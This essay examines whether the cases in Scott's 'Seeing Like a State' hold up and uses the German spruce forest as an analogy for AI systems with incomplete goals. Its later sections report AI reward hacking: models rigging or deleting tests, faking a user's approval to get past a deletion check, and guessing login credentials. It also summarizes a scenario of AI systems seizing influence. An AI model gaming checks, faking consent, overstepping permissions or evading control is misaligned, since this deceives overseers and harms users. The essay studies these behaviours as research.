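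Many of the scientific foresters were replanting land that people had already stripped, although popular versions tend to begin with a flourishing natural forest. Powers (1999), in *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests*, describes a Europe that was running out of wood by the eighteenth century. Forest had once covered four fifths of France, but by 1789 it covered 14 percent. Planting was not new, since Nuremberg had sown several hundred hectares of burned land with pine, spruce and fir in 1368.

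Some of the planted spruce did grow badly. Foresters documented stunted stands in the lower-lying state forests of Saxony in the 1920s, and German foresters had been warning about disease and worn-out soil since at least the 1880s. But Powers, a researcher at the US Forest Service who reviewed experience from around the world, finds that obvious declines are rare and blames them on poor soil management. He also says a plantation may wear out its soil more slowly than a wheat field. Once the treetops close over, trees meet half to two thirds of their yearly need for nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus by drawing them out of old leaves before the leaves drop. Powers expects the controversy to last until someone conclusively demonstrates that yields can be sustained.

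The most direct test is to measure successive generations of spruce in the same place. Foresters did this in a uniform area of about 100 hectares in southwestern Sweden, where the first generation grew mainly between 1880 and 1919 and the second between 1950 and 1989. In its first 40 years, the second generation produced 40 percent more wood than the first, and its tallest trees were about 20 percent taller.

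This may not refute Scott. Air pollution has been depositing nitrogen on Swedish forests since about 1950, which fertilizes them. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2018), in *Wood density reduced while wood volume growth accelerated in Central European forests*, find that Central European stands have grown faster since 1870, and attribute this partly to rising temperatures and longer growing seasons. The wood has also become less dense, so volume overstates the gain in wood mass. Pretzsch and del Río attribute the changes in growth to climate and airborne deposits rather than to anything foresters did. A stand on damaged soil could therefore outgrow the one before it, and nobody knows how well the same trees would have grown in the air of 1850.

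The loss that Scott reports, 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations, also compares later spruce with earlier spruce, not with the forest that came before. If the first plantation produced twice as much timber as the old mixed woodland, a 30 percent decline would still leave later plantations producing 1.4 times as much as the woodland. The real ratio varied from place to place, but long-running experimental plots have shown that pure Norway spruce yields far more wood than mixed stands on many sites. Germany never gave the species up, and spruce still covered about a quarter of its forest area in 2012. The yield figures don't measure the fodder, nuts and firewood that villagers lost, so they don't weaken that part of Scott's account.

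Historians have also questioned how far science was to blame. Uekötter (2011) argues in *The Magic Of One* that monoculture was only ever a practice, with no scientific theory behind it. Some scientists opposed it because they wanted forestry to be rational. Henrik Hesselman, who came to direct Sweden's forest research institute, wanted the highest possible yields and in 1922 condemned pure conifer plantings on old beech land as "abominations". In the same period, some German foresters turned to a method called *Dauerwald*, or permanent forest, felling selected trees instead of clearing whole stands. Foresters were able to recognize their profession's mistakes, though it took several decades.

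Uniform spruce forests do seem fragile. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) quotes a report in *Science* about a couple who bought nearly 500 hectares in eastern Germany in 2002. Their neat rows of Norway spruce were green until about 2017, but within four years one hillside was bare ground and brambles. According to the report, climate change triggered the wider dieback, and Germans are arguing fiercely about how to manage the remaining forest. This case supports Scott's point about uniformity better than his point about soil.

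### Who took the grain

Research on the Soviet famine suggests that people starved because the government took food they needed, rather than because planners misunderstood farming. In *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, the economists Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) assembled records of harvests, grain collections and deaths for nineteen provinces. The government had inflated its published harvest figures to make its policies look successful, so the economists calculated more accurate ones using a report that only the most senior officials saw. The report gave the share of each harvest that the state had taken, and the state had also recorded the amount, so they could divide the amount by the share to get the size of the harvest.

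| Year | Ukrainian grain harvest (million tons) | Taken by the state (million tons) | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% |

After the 1932 harvest, the Soviet Union had enough food to avoid the famine. Rural Ukrainians had about half a kilogram of grain per person per day. By the fairly generous Soviet guidelines of the 1920s, they needed 0.78 kilograms. If the state had taken nothing from the countryside, they would have had 1.01. If it had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's own cities, the average would have been 0.79, and the other republics had grown enough to feed themselves.

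Markevich and colleagues then compared provinces with similar harvests per person. In provinces where ethnic Ukrainians made up more of the population, more people died and the state had taken more grain. They estimate that deaths in Ukraine would have been 92 percent lower if ethnic Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else. Historians still disagree about intent. Davies and Wheatcroft (2006), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33*, accept that Stalin's policies were ruthless and brutal, but see no serious grounds for thinking that he set out to starve the peasants.

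Bad farming policy still played a part. Ukraine's harvest fell by about 60 percent in two years, partly because of the state's demands. Where the 1931 grain collection left people too little to eat, they ate their seed grain and had less to sow the next spring. Historians also blame the weather, a smaller sown area and weeds, but they dispute how much each contributed. Markevich and colleagues find that harvests don't explain which provinces lost the most people, but they compare provinces with each other, so their method is little help in judging the effect of a decline that hit every province at once.

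Some warnings of the famine clearly reached the planners, although in Weyl's account they punished the people who brought warnings and so stopped hearing them. News of starvation reached Moscow after the 1931 harvest, but the government didn't reduce its collections. In August 1932 Stalin wrote that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against the grain quotas, and he worried about losing Ukraine. In January 1933, with deaths near their peak, Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus so that peasants couldn't leave. Better information about farming would not have changed much, because the leadership treated the shortage as sabotage.

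### What villagization did in Tanzania

Specialists agree with Scott that forced resettlement damaged Tanzanian farming. The political scientist Leander Schneider has written probably the most thorough history of the program. A review of it, Good Authority's *What can you learn from a book about a historical policy*, lists disrupted harvests, abandoned houses and fields that contributed to a food crisis, and soil exhaustion where people crowded together. Drought hit in the same years, so villagization was not the only cause of the grain imports.

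Schneider disagrees with Scott about the cause. Scott emphasizes the planners' taste for straight rows and tidy maps. *The Drama of Development* (Bähre and Lecocq 2007) summarizes an article in which Schneider uses Tanzanian archives to argue against this emphasis. Schneider thinks the explanation should center on authoritarian government and the power struggles that came with it, while Scott treats authoritarianism as one of several preconditions. Nyerere first wanted villagers to govern themselves, but he resorted to force after deciding that the people who wouldn't move were stubborn and ignorant.

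Bähre and Lecocq add that most African states had little information about their populations. Censuses were incomplete, land records were poor and tax systems didn't work, so governments tried to make people legible and to use that legibility at the same time. German foresters had counted their trees before rearranging them, but Tanzanian officials moved millions of people without knowing much about them. The Tanzanian failure therefore looks more like the result of a lack of measurement than of measurement itself.

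*Self reliance and the state* (Lal, 2012) disputes the picture of a controlling state and its victims. It finds that dealings between villagers and officials kept changing between 1967 and 1975, and were far less rigid and sinister than Scott and others describe. *Engendering Villagization* records women in the southern region of Lindi describing lasting benefits from resettlement. They were looking back after more than thirty years, and many still supported Nyerere's party, so their memories are weak evidence about the average villager.

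*State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 80 percent of rural Tanzanians were living in planned villages within a few years. The government had also rewritten the school curriculum to teach national unity. People who were in primary school at the time were exposed to both the villages and the new lessons, while people slightly older or younger missed the lessons. The paper uses survey data to compare these age groups in districts that had moved more or fewer of their people.

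Two decades after the policy ended, the exposed group identified more with Tanzania and less with their ethnic group. The effect was modest but real, at 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra villagization. Men in that group were also about 6 percentage points more likely to marry outside their ethnic group. They trusted the state more, but were more willing to accept one-party rule and less inclined to hold the government to account. Villagization without the schooling seems to have done little for national identity. According to DRG Links' research digest *The origins of state capacity*, the program also improved local public services in ethnically mixed communities but didn't produce economic growth.

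Villagization therefore failed as a farming program but partly succeeded at building a nation. The weaker demand for accountability also fits the sinister interpretation that Lal rejects, although a policy can have that effect without anyone planning it.

### Ten failures out of a thousand

Suppose that governments have tried 1,000 large schemes. An author could fill a book with ten failures whether 1 percent of the schemes failed or 90 percent, so readers can't learn from the book which rate is right. Social scientists call choosing cases because they failed "selecting on the outcome."

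If the author had chosen ten schemes at random and all ten had failed, the reader could rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, because at that rate ten failures out of ten would practically never happen. At a rate of 90 percent, it would happen about 35 percent of the time. The schemes were not chosen at random, so the book can't settle whether Alexander is right to suspect that Scott's cases are famous because they are rare.

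Selecting on the outcome also makes it harder to identify causes. If all ten failures happened under authoritarian governments, but nearly all of the 1,000 schemes did too, then the type of government doesn't explain why some schemes failed and others succeeded. To test Scott's claim about his four conditions, someone would have to find the schemes that met all four and count how many succeeded. A close study of one failure can still show how it happened, as the Ukrainian grain figures do, because that depends on evidence from that case.

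Any count also depends on what qualifies as a failure. Bähre and Lecocq see a "Catch 22" in Scott's approach. On Scott's account, a plan carried out in full destroys people's existing livelihoods, while a plan that seems to work does so because people have quietly adapted it, which he takes as evidence that the plan itself was no good. By that standard, nearly every scheme fails. The count also depends on when a scheme is judged, since German forestry still looked like a success in 1850.

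### Large schemes that worked

France adopted the metric system by law in 1795. It was so unpopular that Napoleon allowed modified versions of the old units in 1812, and the metric system became compulsory only in 1840. The old measures had carried local information. Some peasants measured a field by the days it took to plow, which was a better guide to the work ahead than its area. The new units let strangers trade without arguing over whose bushel to use, and almost every country has since adopted them.

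London's main sewers were as centralized as anything in Scott's book, and they protected Londoners. The city built them after the summer of 1858, when the stench of the Thames drove members of Parliament from their rooms. London's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, was worst in a part of the East End that the new sewers didn't serve yet. The sewers protected the city by carrying its sewage farther downstream, where for years they released it into the river untreated.

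Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. The vaccine killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients, and vaccinators in South Asia sometimes used force. The campaign came to rely on local information. When vaccine ran short in eastern Nigeria in 1966, the epidemiologist William Foege asked missionaries to report cases by radio and vaccinated only the people around each outbreak. This stopped the disease there well before most people had been vaccinated, and the global program adopted the method.

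Promoters of the Green Revolution, like Soviet agricultural planners, favored uniform crops and outside experts. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers planted new short-stemmed varieties and gave them more fertilizer and water. Farmers with irrigation gained first. Wells in Punjab have been lowering the water table ever since, so assessments of this case could also change.

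In several of these cases, people could refuse. Napoleon made concessions on the old units, English parents won the right in 1898 to decline smallpox vaccination for their children, and Indian farmers could keep planting their old wheat. This fits Scott's idea that the worst outcomes are less likely when a society can resist. But these schemes were listed because they worked, so like Scott's cases, they are not a random sample.

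### What censuses and land surveys change

Researchers on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, come closer to a fair sample because they compare many governments whatever the result. Alston and Carugati, in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, cite six such studies published between 2017 and 2024, covering censuses, land registers and other ways states gather information. Lee and Zhang, for example, judge how well a state knows its people from the ages in its census. Where many people don't know their exact age and officials can't check, too many recorded ages end in 0 or 5.

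Alston and Carugati conclude from this work that information about citizens is part of state capacity, because a government without it can't tax people, protect them or provide services. They also think a government can collect too much. When people know that the state is watching them, they censor themselves and trust it less, which makes them less willing to cooperate. These findings are mostly about what governments are able to do, and a capable government can do harm. For example, the early Soviet state divided its territory into national units down to the village level, and Markevich and colleagues note that this made it easier to carry out policies aimed at one ethnic group.

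Scott's *Seeing Like a State* also leaves out people who suffered because a state knew too little about its subjects. DeLong's reply to Scott in Cato Unbound gives an example from the Roman Empire under Justinian. In 542 the emperor complained that great landowners were hiring away his soldiers for private business, and DeLong says the landowners used the soldiers to beat up tenants. A tenant named Anoup, whose cattle had died and who owed 15 gold coins, wrote to his landlord Flavius Apion begging for mercy and calling himself a slave, which he legally wasn't. Justinian could do little about men like Apion, partly because Apion had also headed the emperor's own administration. Any estimate of the harm done by legibility should weigh people like Anoup against the victims of planning, but nobody knows how many there were.

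### Which uses of the cases hold up

The forest is still as good an illustration as it ever was, provided the writer treats it as a parable, which is what Scott called it, and doesn't claim that Germany's forests died. It can also still show that competent foresters with good records can damage the soil they depend on, because this happened in at least some places.

Claims about mechanism need more care because the cases no longer share a single mechanism. The forest case supports a claim about slow, unmeasured damage, but only for certain soils and methods. The famine supports a claim about rulers who take what they want and treat complaints as treason. Tanzania's rulers behaved this way to some extent, but if Bähre and Lecocq are right, there was also a good deal of ignorance. The forest case can support the argument that optimizing a measure destroys what the measure leaves out, but the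 other two offer little support for it.

Scott's cases can't be used to estimate how often grand plans fail. They therefore don't support the first claim in the argument that grand plans usually fail and that grand plans for or by AI will probably fail too.

Policy advice depends on which mechanism caused the failure. Better soil monitoring might have helped the foresters sooner. In Ukraine, the government already knew that people were starving, and the people needed the power to keep their grain or leave.

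## The forest as a misspecified objective

Of Scott's cases, the German forest comes closest to a machine with an incomplete goal, because the foresters really were maximizing a quantity. A strong version of the argument from the forest to AI has four premises:

1. The planner optimizes only the part of what matters that somebody can measure.
2. The unmeasured parts compete with the measured part for land, money, attention or some other limited resource.
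3. Optimizing the measured part hard enough therefore takes nearly everything away from the unmeasured parts.
4. AI systems optimize harder than human planners do.

If all four hold, an AI system with an incomplete goal will treat whatever its designers left out roughly as the foresters treated the villagers' fodder, only faster and more thoroughly. This can happen without malicious designers or a malfunction. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who makes the point more generally. When a system optimizes many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, though the forest has the advantage of being a real case.

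The comparison works term by term as follows.

| Part of the argument | The forest | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Officials managing a prince's revenue | The company that trains the system, or its customer |
| The measured goal | Yearly yield of salable wood | A reward in training, or a business figure such as clicks |
| What the goal leaves out | Fodder, nuts, bedding, soil life | Anything the reward doesn't register |
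| The limited resource | Ground, light, labor | Computing time, money, users' attention |
| The optimizer | Foresters replanting to a plan | The training process, and later the trained system |
| Evidence of success | Yield tables | Test scores |

The analogy is weakest in the row for the optimizer. The foresters could walk through the woods and see what they were doing, but AI has two optimizers, and neither is much like a forester. Training searches through possible versions of a system for one that scores well, and the finished system may then search through possible actions in the world. The forestry case resembles a finished system managing something large, while most of the laboratory evidence comes from training and testing.

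### A model of incomplete goals

Even a carefully written goal can be incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's goal to a legal contract, which rarely covers every situation because writing a complete one would be impossible or too expensive. Since gaps are to be expected, the question is how much harm they do.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) answer it with a mathematical model of the first three premises. The state of the world is a list of L attributes. A human wants more of every attribute but can act only through a robot. Raising any attribute uses up part of a limited common budget, and each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The human gives the robot a proxy that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as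 far as possible.

Their first theorem shows that if this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. To see why, suppose the robot has stopped while an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have stopped.

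Hitting the floor isn't necessarily a disaster, so a second theorem gives conditions under which the human's loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must have a floor low enough to allow a loss of that size. Diminishing returns in each attribute are nearly enough to meet the first condition. The result holds whichever attributes the human mentions and whatever route the robot takes.

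In one of the paper's examples, the designers of a content recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and variety are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. The same happens with any other pair of attributes.

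A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, summarized the main theorem more bluntly, saying that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly "if there is an arbitrarily poor area of the space." This is a fair comment on the size of the harm, which the theorem more or less assumes, but it omits the more useful point that the robot has a reason to head for that area even though nobody asked it to. The NeurIPS summary of the reviews also recorded a doubt about whether the results apply to real systems.

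### Nine units of forest

Suppose a forest has nine units of growing capacity to divide among timber (t), game (g) and forage (f), and that people's welfare is √t + √g + √f. The square roots give diminishing returns, so the first unit given to any use adds more welfare than the ninth. The planner counts only timber, and takes capacity equally from game and forage to grow more of it.

| Timber | Game | Forage | Welfare |
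|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 5.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The planner's own measure improves in every row. Welfare also improves at first, because the forest started with too little timber. It peaks at three units of each and doesn't fall below its starting level until timber has grown more than fivefold. After that the losses speed up. The second unit of timber adds about 0.16 to welfare, while the ninth subtracts about 1.2. A planner who asked the villagers early on would have heard, correctly, that the plan was working.

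The example depends on the square roots. If welfare were t + g + f, it would equal nine however the planner divided the forest, and turning everything into timber would harm nobody. So the premise that strong optimization does damage holds only if people want some of each thing and would refuse to trade the last of the forage for any amount of timber. That seems right for villagers who have animals to feed, but it's less obvious that it holds for every goal somebody might give a computer.

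### When maximizing a proxy does harm

Neth accepts the theorem about floors but thinks the condition for serious harm is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm may never happen. If the floors are high enough, the robot runs out of things to take away while the human is still better off than at the start. It is too strong because it excludes any measure of welfare with a worst possible value, although an incomplete goal can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Welfare in the nine-unit forest, for example, can't go below zero.

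Neth replaces this with a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The nine-unit forest meets this condition when it starts at (1, 4, 4). With no game, the highest possible welfare is about 4.2, less than the original 5, even when the nine units are split between timber and forage in the best way.

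If villagers and shipbuilders have already stripped the forest, leaving one unit of timber and half a unit each of game and forage, welfare is only 2.4, and a plantation that grows nothing but timber raises it to 3. Actual Balance fails in this case. Much of the land that German foresters planted had been in roughly this state, so the same plan could have hurt one district and helped another. Even in the stripped district, the plantation would provide much less welfare than the 5.2 that a balanced forest could offer. Neth has a weaker condition for this case, Minimal Balance, which requires only that the best possible state keep some unmentioned attribute above its floor.

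All of these results are about the long run. Neth notes that they don't show how soon the trouble starts, because that would require assumptions about the path the optimizer takes.

The measure so far has been accurate but incomplete, but measures can also contain errors, and then the outcome depends on how extreme the errors get. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a score as the sum of a true value and an error, and study what happens to the true value as someone selects for higher scores. If both follow a bell curve and the true value varies more than the error, selection keeps finding better options. If the true value has twice the variance of an independent error, about two thirds of an extremely high score comes from the true value. The score becomes useless for ranking the very best options, but it does no harm. They call this the benign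 form of Goodhart's law.

In the harmful case, huge errors are much more common than huge true values, and the largest errors tend to come with the smallest true values. An extreme proxy score is then almost all error, and the true value falls toward zero as the score climbs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise finds that strong optimization can stay useful, become useless or turn harmful, depending on how extreme the errors are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that these mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimization doesn't always lower real performance.

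The work on measurement error matters more for AI than for forestry, since foresters could count trees quite well. If an automatic grader gives full marks to an empty program, the error is enormous, and a search through enough programs will probably find it.

### What happened to the soil

The villagers' losses fit the model of a shared budget. Little grass grows under dense rows of spruce, and crews that clear deadwood take away the villagers' kindling. The soil's decline, where it occurred, doesn't fit, because timber needed soil life rather than competing with it for resources. In the model, the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute at its minimum forever while the proxy stays at its maximum, but in Scott's forest the proxy itself eventually fell.

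Suppose each generation of pure spruce reduces the amount of wood the ground can grow by 13 percent. A plantation that yields 9 units of timber from its first planting will yield 7.8 from the second and 6.8 from the third, a loss of 24 percent, which is within the range that Scott quotes. A mixed forest that yielded a steady 8 units would look worse to the first generation of foresters, but over three generations it would produce 24 units, compared with the plantation's 23.6.

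Even a forester who cared only about timber should have wanted to protect the soil, because the trees depended on it. The plan failed because nobody understood the soil well enough and the damage took a long time to appear. A fuller list of what people valued in a forest would not have fixed that, but better forecasts might have. Those forecasts would still have given the forester no reason to accommodate the villagers' cows.

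This makes it unclear whether the fourth premise supports or weakens the argument. If AI systems are better than people at predicting the consequences of a plan, they should be less likely to ruin something their own goal depends on. But they may also be better at finding the last scraps of anything it doesn't depend on. The soil was exhausted because people didn't foresee the consequences of their plan, so citing it as a warning about superintelligent AI uses a mistake made in ignorance to illustrate a danger that comes from competence.

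Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, and the delay also causes trouble for the second. The first is to prevent the robot from changing the attributes that the proxy leaves out. The second is to let the human look at the world at regular intervals and then replace the proxy or switch the robot off. In the nine-unit forest, the human would start by asking for timber, because an extra unit of it adds the most to welfare, and would stop the robot at (3, 3, 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this supervision can guarantee improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react.

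Neth objects that the human would have to know how much each attribute currently matters, even though people use proxies because they can't measure such things. Neth suggests the less demanding rule of stopping when life seems to be getting worse. This won't find the best outcome but should avoid the worst ones. Neth admits that even this rule is difficult to apply if the effects are delayed, as they were in the spruce plantations, or have several possible causes.

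### Whose goal the forest served

The first premise includes the phrase "what matters" but doesn't specify to whom. If Alexander's *Book Review* is right that many of the schemes Scott describes gave states the control they wanted, the planners in those cases had stated their goals well enough, but the villagers didn't share those goals.

In the nine-unit forest, suppose only timber matters to the prince's treasury. Then (9, 0, 0) is the best possible outcome for the treasury, and the foresters have delivered it. The plan left out game and forage because they mattered to other people, who had no say in it, not because anyone forgot them.

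A rough way to tell a badly stated goal from one that serves someone else is to ask whether the person who set it would change it after seeing the result. An official who saw the soil failing would have wanted a different plan, as foresters eventually did. The same official might have seen a village without fodder and carried on, with or without regret. Alexander mentions a clearer case, the rebuilding of Paris in the nineteenth century, whose planners openly meant to break up poor neighborhoods where rebels could easily barricade the narrow streets. Because the planners intended this, the families who lost their homes were not victims of a misspecified objective.

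Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can't represent this problem, because it contains one human with one utility function. In their content recommendation example, the designers' goals include the community's well-being, so losing it counts as an error by the designers' own standards. A company that cared only about advertising revenue would have no alignment problem in this sense, although its users would.

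The forest is a misspecified objective if true welfare means everyone's welfare, whatever the treasury wanted. Neth's version of the model allows this reading, since its utility function can stand for moral value and its attributes can be the well-being of different people. But calling the forest misspecified is then less helpful for finding a remedy, because the treasury had no wish to optimize everyone's welfare and wouldn't have adopted a more complete formula if someone had written it out. Neth also explains Minimal Balance by imagining the attributes as parties bargaining over a fixed budget, some of whom the proxy doesn't represent. The villagers were almost literally such unrepresented parties, and they needed enforceable rights to the woods or some other way to make the treasury bargain with them.

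An argument about AI that uses the forest analogy should therefore specify whether it is about the damaged soil or the lost fodder. The soil illustrates how developers could harm their own interests, and the fodder how they could harm everyone else. The second risk remains even if alignment research succeeds at making systems do what their owners intend.

### Windows and bushels

The French tax on doors and windows went wrong in another way, because householders changed what the state was counting. Suppose the owner of a house with ten windows bricks up four. To collect the same amount, the treasury has to raise the rate on the remaining six by two thirds, which gives the owner a stronger reason to brick up another. This failure doesn't require a shared budget or much optimization by the tax office.

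Some feudal lords in France increased what peasants owed by enlarging the bushel. Custom fixed the dues as a number of bushels, and raising that number would have caused an uproar. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Scott gives an estimate that the bushel used for the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. A peasant who owed 30 bushels throughout that period would have been delivering the equivalent of 40 old bushels by the end.

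Programmers who train AI models have encountered close variants of both tricks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup. Developers take a bug that was fixed in a public software project and restore the code to its state before the fix. The model has to fix the bug, and it earns a reward if its code passes hidden tests that fail on the old version. Passing the tests is a proxy for a correct fix.

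A model can pass the tests by writing special cases for their inputs, which is like bricking up a window. It can also modify or delete the tests, which is more like enlarging the bushel. The paper investigates a third method, in which the model finds the official repair in the environment instead of working one out. Developers usually build these environments by copying the project's entire repository, which may still contain the official repair. Training reinforces any of these methods just as it would an honest repair.

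### Raters and graders

Modern language models don't have a single hand-written goal comparable to a forester's yield table. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes training with example instructions and good responses, human preference data, records of tool use, and reinforcement learning on reasoning and theorem-proving problems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, the company pays workers to choose between answers and also trains its models toward values set out in a written constitution.

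A person comparing two answers responds to tone, honesty, tact and much else that nobody had to list, which weakens the first premise. Neth distinguishes proxies that omit features, proxies that weigh the right features wrongly, and proxies that merely correlate with the real goal. The theorem about floors mainly concerns the first kind. Human ratings seem closer to the other two, though raters still can't reward what they don't notice.

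However, developers do turn the ratings back into a formula. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning from human preferences first trains a reward model to predict people's judgments, and then optimizes the prediction. It describes 2023 experiments in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized harder and harder against such a reward model. The predicted score kept rising while real performance peaked and then declined, much like timber and welfare in the nine-unit forest. But another fixed model, standing in for human raters, measured that "real performance". The experiments are therefore good evidence about what happens when someone optimizes an imitation of a judge, but weaker evidence about how far the result departs from what people want.

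Much of the training for coding and computer use relies on automatic checks, and here models plainly do game their graders. One way to measure this is to set a task that has no honest solution, so that any apparent success must be a cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates for that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6:

| Impossible task | Instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
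|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 in every row, and even less when explicitly told not to. It still cheated on a fifth of the impossible coding tasks even after that instruction, and Opus 4.6 cheated more on the computer tasks after it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models from different companies in text games with deliberate loopholes, and also found that instructions reduced cheating without ending it. Most of the models cheated more as the games got harder. Models that could remember earlier games tended to cheat again after cheating once.

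More training of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put models into simple text worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. Leading models often earned a high reward but failed on the hidden score. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the visible reward to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models soon settled on a strategy that earned a high reward before they had tried the safe one, so they never discovered it. Some behavior that looked safe came from misunderstanding the environment.

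These results give only partial support to the claim that AI systems optimize harder than planners. Neth thinks proxy failure is especially relevant to AI, partly because developers often train AI systems under heavy optimization pressure. Training can also try far more options than a forester, who saw the results of perhaps one planting in a career. But more optimization pressure doesn't always lead to more cheating. Mythos Preview was the more capable model in the table and cheated less, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheats in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. Developers have been working on the problem, whereas foresters saw no early reason in their trees to do so. But in a later assessment of incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems, Anthropic says that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models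 advance. Models may also be getting better at cheating undetected, which makes a low rate of detected cheating less reassuring.

Most of these cases lack the destruction that makes the forest memorable. When an AI model deletes a failing test, the bug remains and the user loses some time and perhaps some money. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theoretical model, by contrast, the optimizer uses up things that people had before it started.

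Two findings in Anthropic's September 2026 card are closer to that. In one, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before Fable 5.1 could delete something, and the model invented a quotation from the user. The check used text as a proxy for consent. Anthropic found models working around safety checks in roughly this way in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses.

The other case began in training, where some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. The reward measured whether the model finished tasks but not whether it had permission to log in, so training increased task completion at the expense of respecting permissions. The model then cheated in related ways in environments it hadn't trained on. Anthropic checked every computer-use environment in that training mix and removed the faulty ones from future runs, whereas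 a forester who had made a similar mistake when planting spruce would have had to wait for the next generation of trees to correct it.

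## Gradual loss of control to measurable goals

Anthropic could remove its faulty training environments because people there noticed the fault and still had the power to fix it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, described a world in which people slowly lose both the ability to notice such faults and the power to fix them.

Christiano describes an AI catastrophe in two parts. In Part I, "going out with a whimper," society gets better and better at reaching goals it can measure and loses control of everything else. This part resembles Scott's account of planning failures. In Part II, "going out with a bang," training happens to produce systems that seek influence and eventually stop cooperating with people. Christiano considers these the most important problems if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means getting an AI system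 to try to do what people want. He was arguing against the usual picture, in which one malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

### How the story goes

Suppose someone wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or they can build a model of his behavior and search for whatever would win his vote. These methods work for any goal that somebody can measure quickly, but not for helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice. That depends on the kind of society he wants, and nobody can find the answer through repeated trials, so the helper has to understand why the advice would be good.

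Christiano lists several other pairs like this. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise someone's reported life satisfaction than to help them live a good life. Institutions already tend to favor the easier goal. He expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can try far more strategies than people can. Human discussion about what sort of future to create still has a lot of influence over society, but he thinks it will gradually lose that influence to reasoning improved by trial and error.

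People will try to use this power well by choosing proxies for what they care about, and the proxies will work for a while. Christiano gives four examples of how they come apart:

- Corporations deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit. Eventually most of the profit comes from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
- Investors own shares in these companies and sometimes try to change the world with the proceeds. Their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.
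- Law enforcement drives down complaints and makes people report feeling safer. In the end it does this by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.
- Legislation seems to address real problems. The most effective way to keep up this impression turns out to be damaging people's ability to perceive problems.

At first people notice such failures, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. But as the system grows more complex, people can no longer work out how to repair it by reasoning alone. They then leave the repairs to trial and error as well, which again needs some easily measured goal. Millions of optimizers, each pursuing something simple, oppose later attempts at large reforms.

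People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. Much of the public senses it, but the reforms they support are poorly aimed. Intellectuals sincerely disagree about whether the situation is bad, since people are getting richer for a while and the trouble looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that does slow down falls behind economically and militarily. By the end, present human values are one of many influences on the future, and not a particularly strong one.

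The post never mentions Scott or any planning case, whether forests, collective farms or model cities. For comparisons with existing institutions, Christiano uses lobbyists, corrupt officials and agents who don't serve the people they work for. He says that none of his concerns are novel, but not where he got them. Readers are therefore the ones who make the comparison to *Seeing Like a State*.

The comparison is reasonable up to a point. The police force in Christiano's story behaves rather like the Soviet government with its inflated harvest figures, but the most senior Soviet officials had better figures in private, and nobody in the story does. The story shares the bad measurement described in Scott's book but not the high modernism, because it has no planner. Each institution drifts by itself, mostly because of competition, and nobody wanted or designed the society that results.

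### What readers made of it

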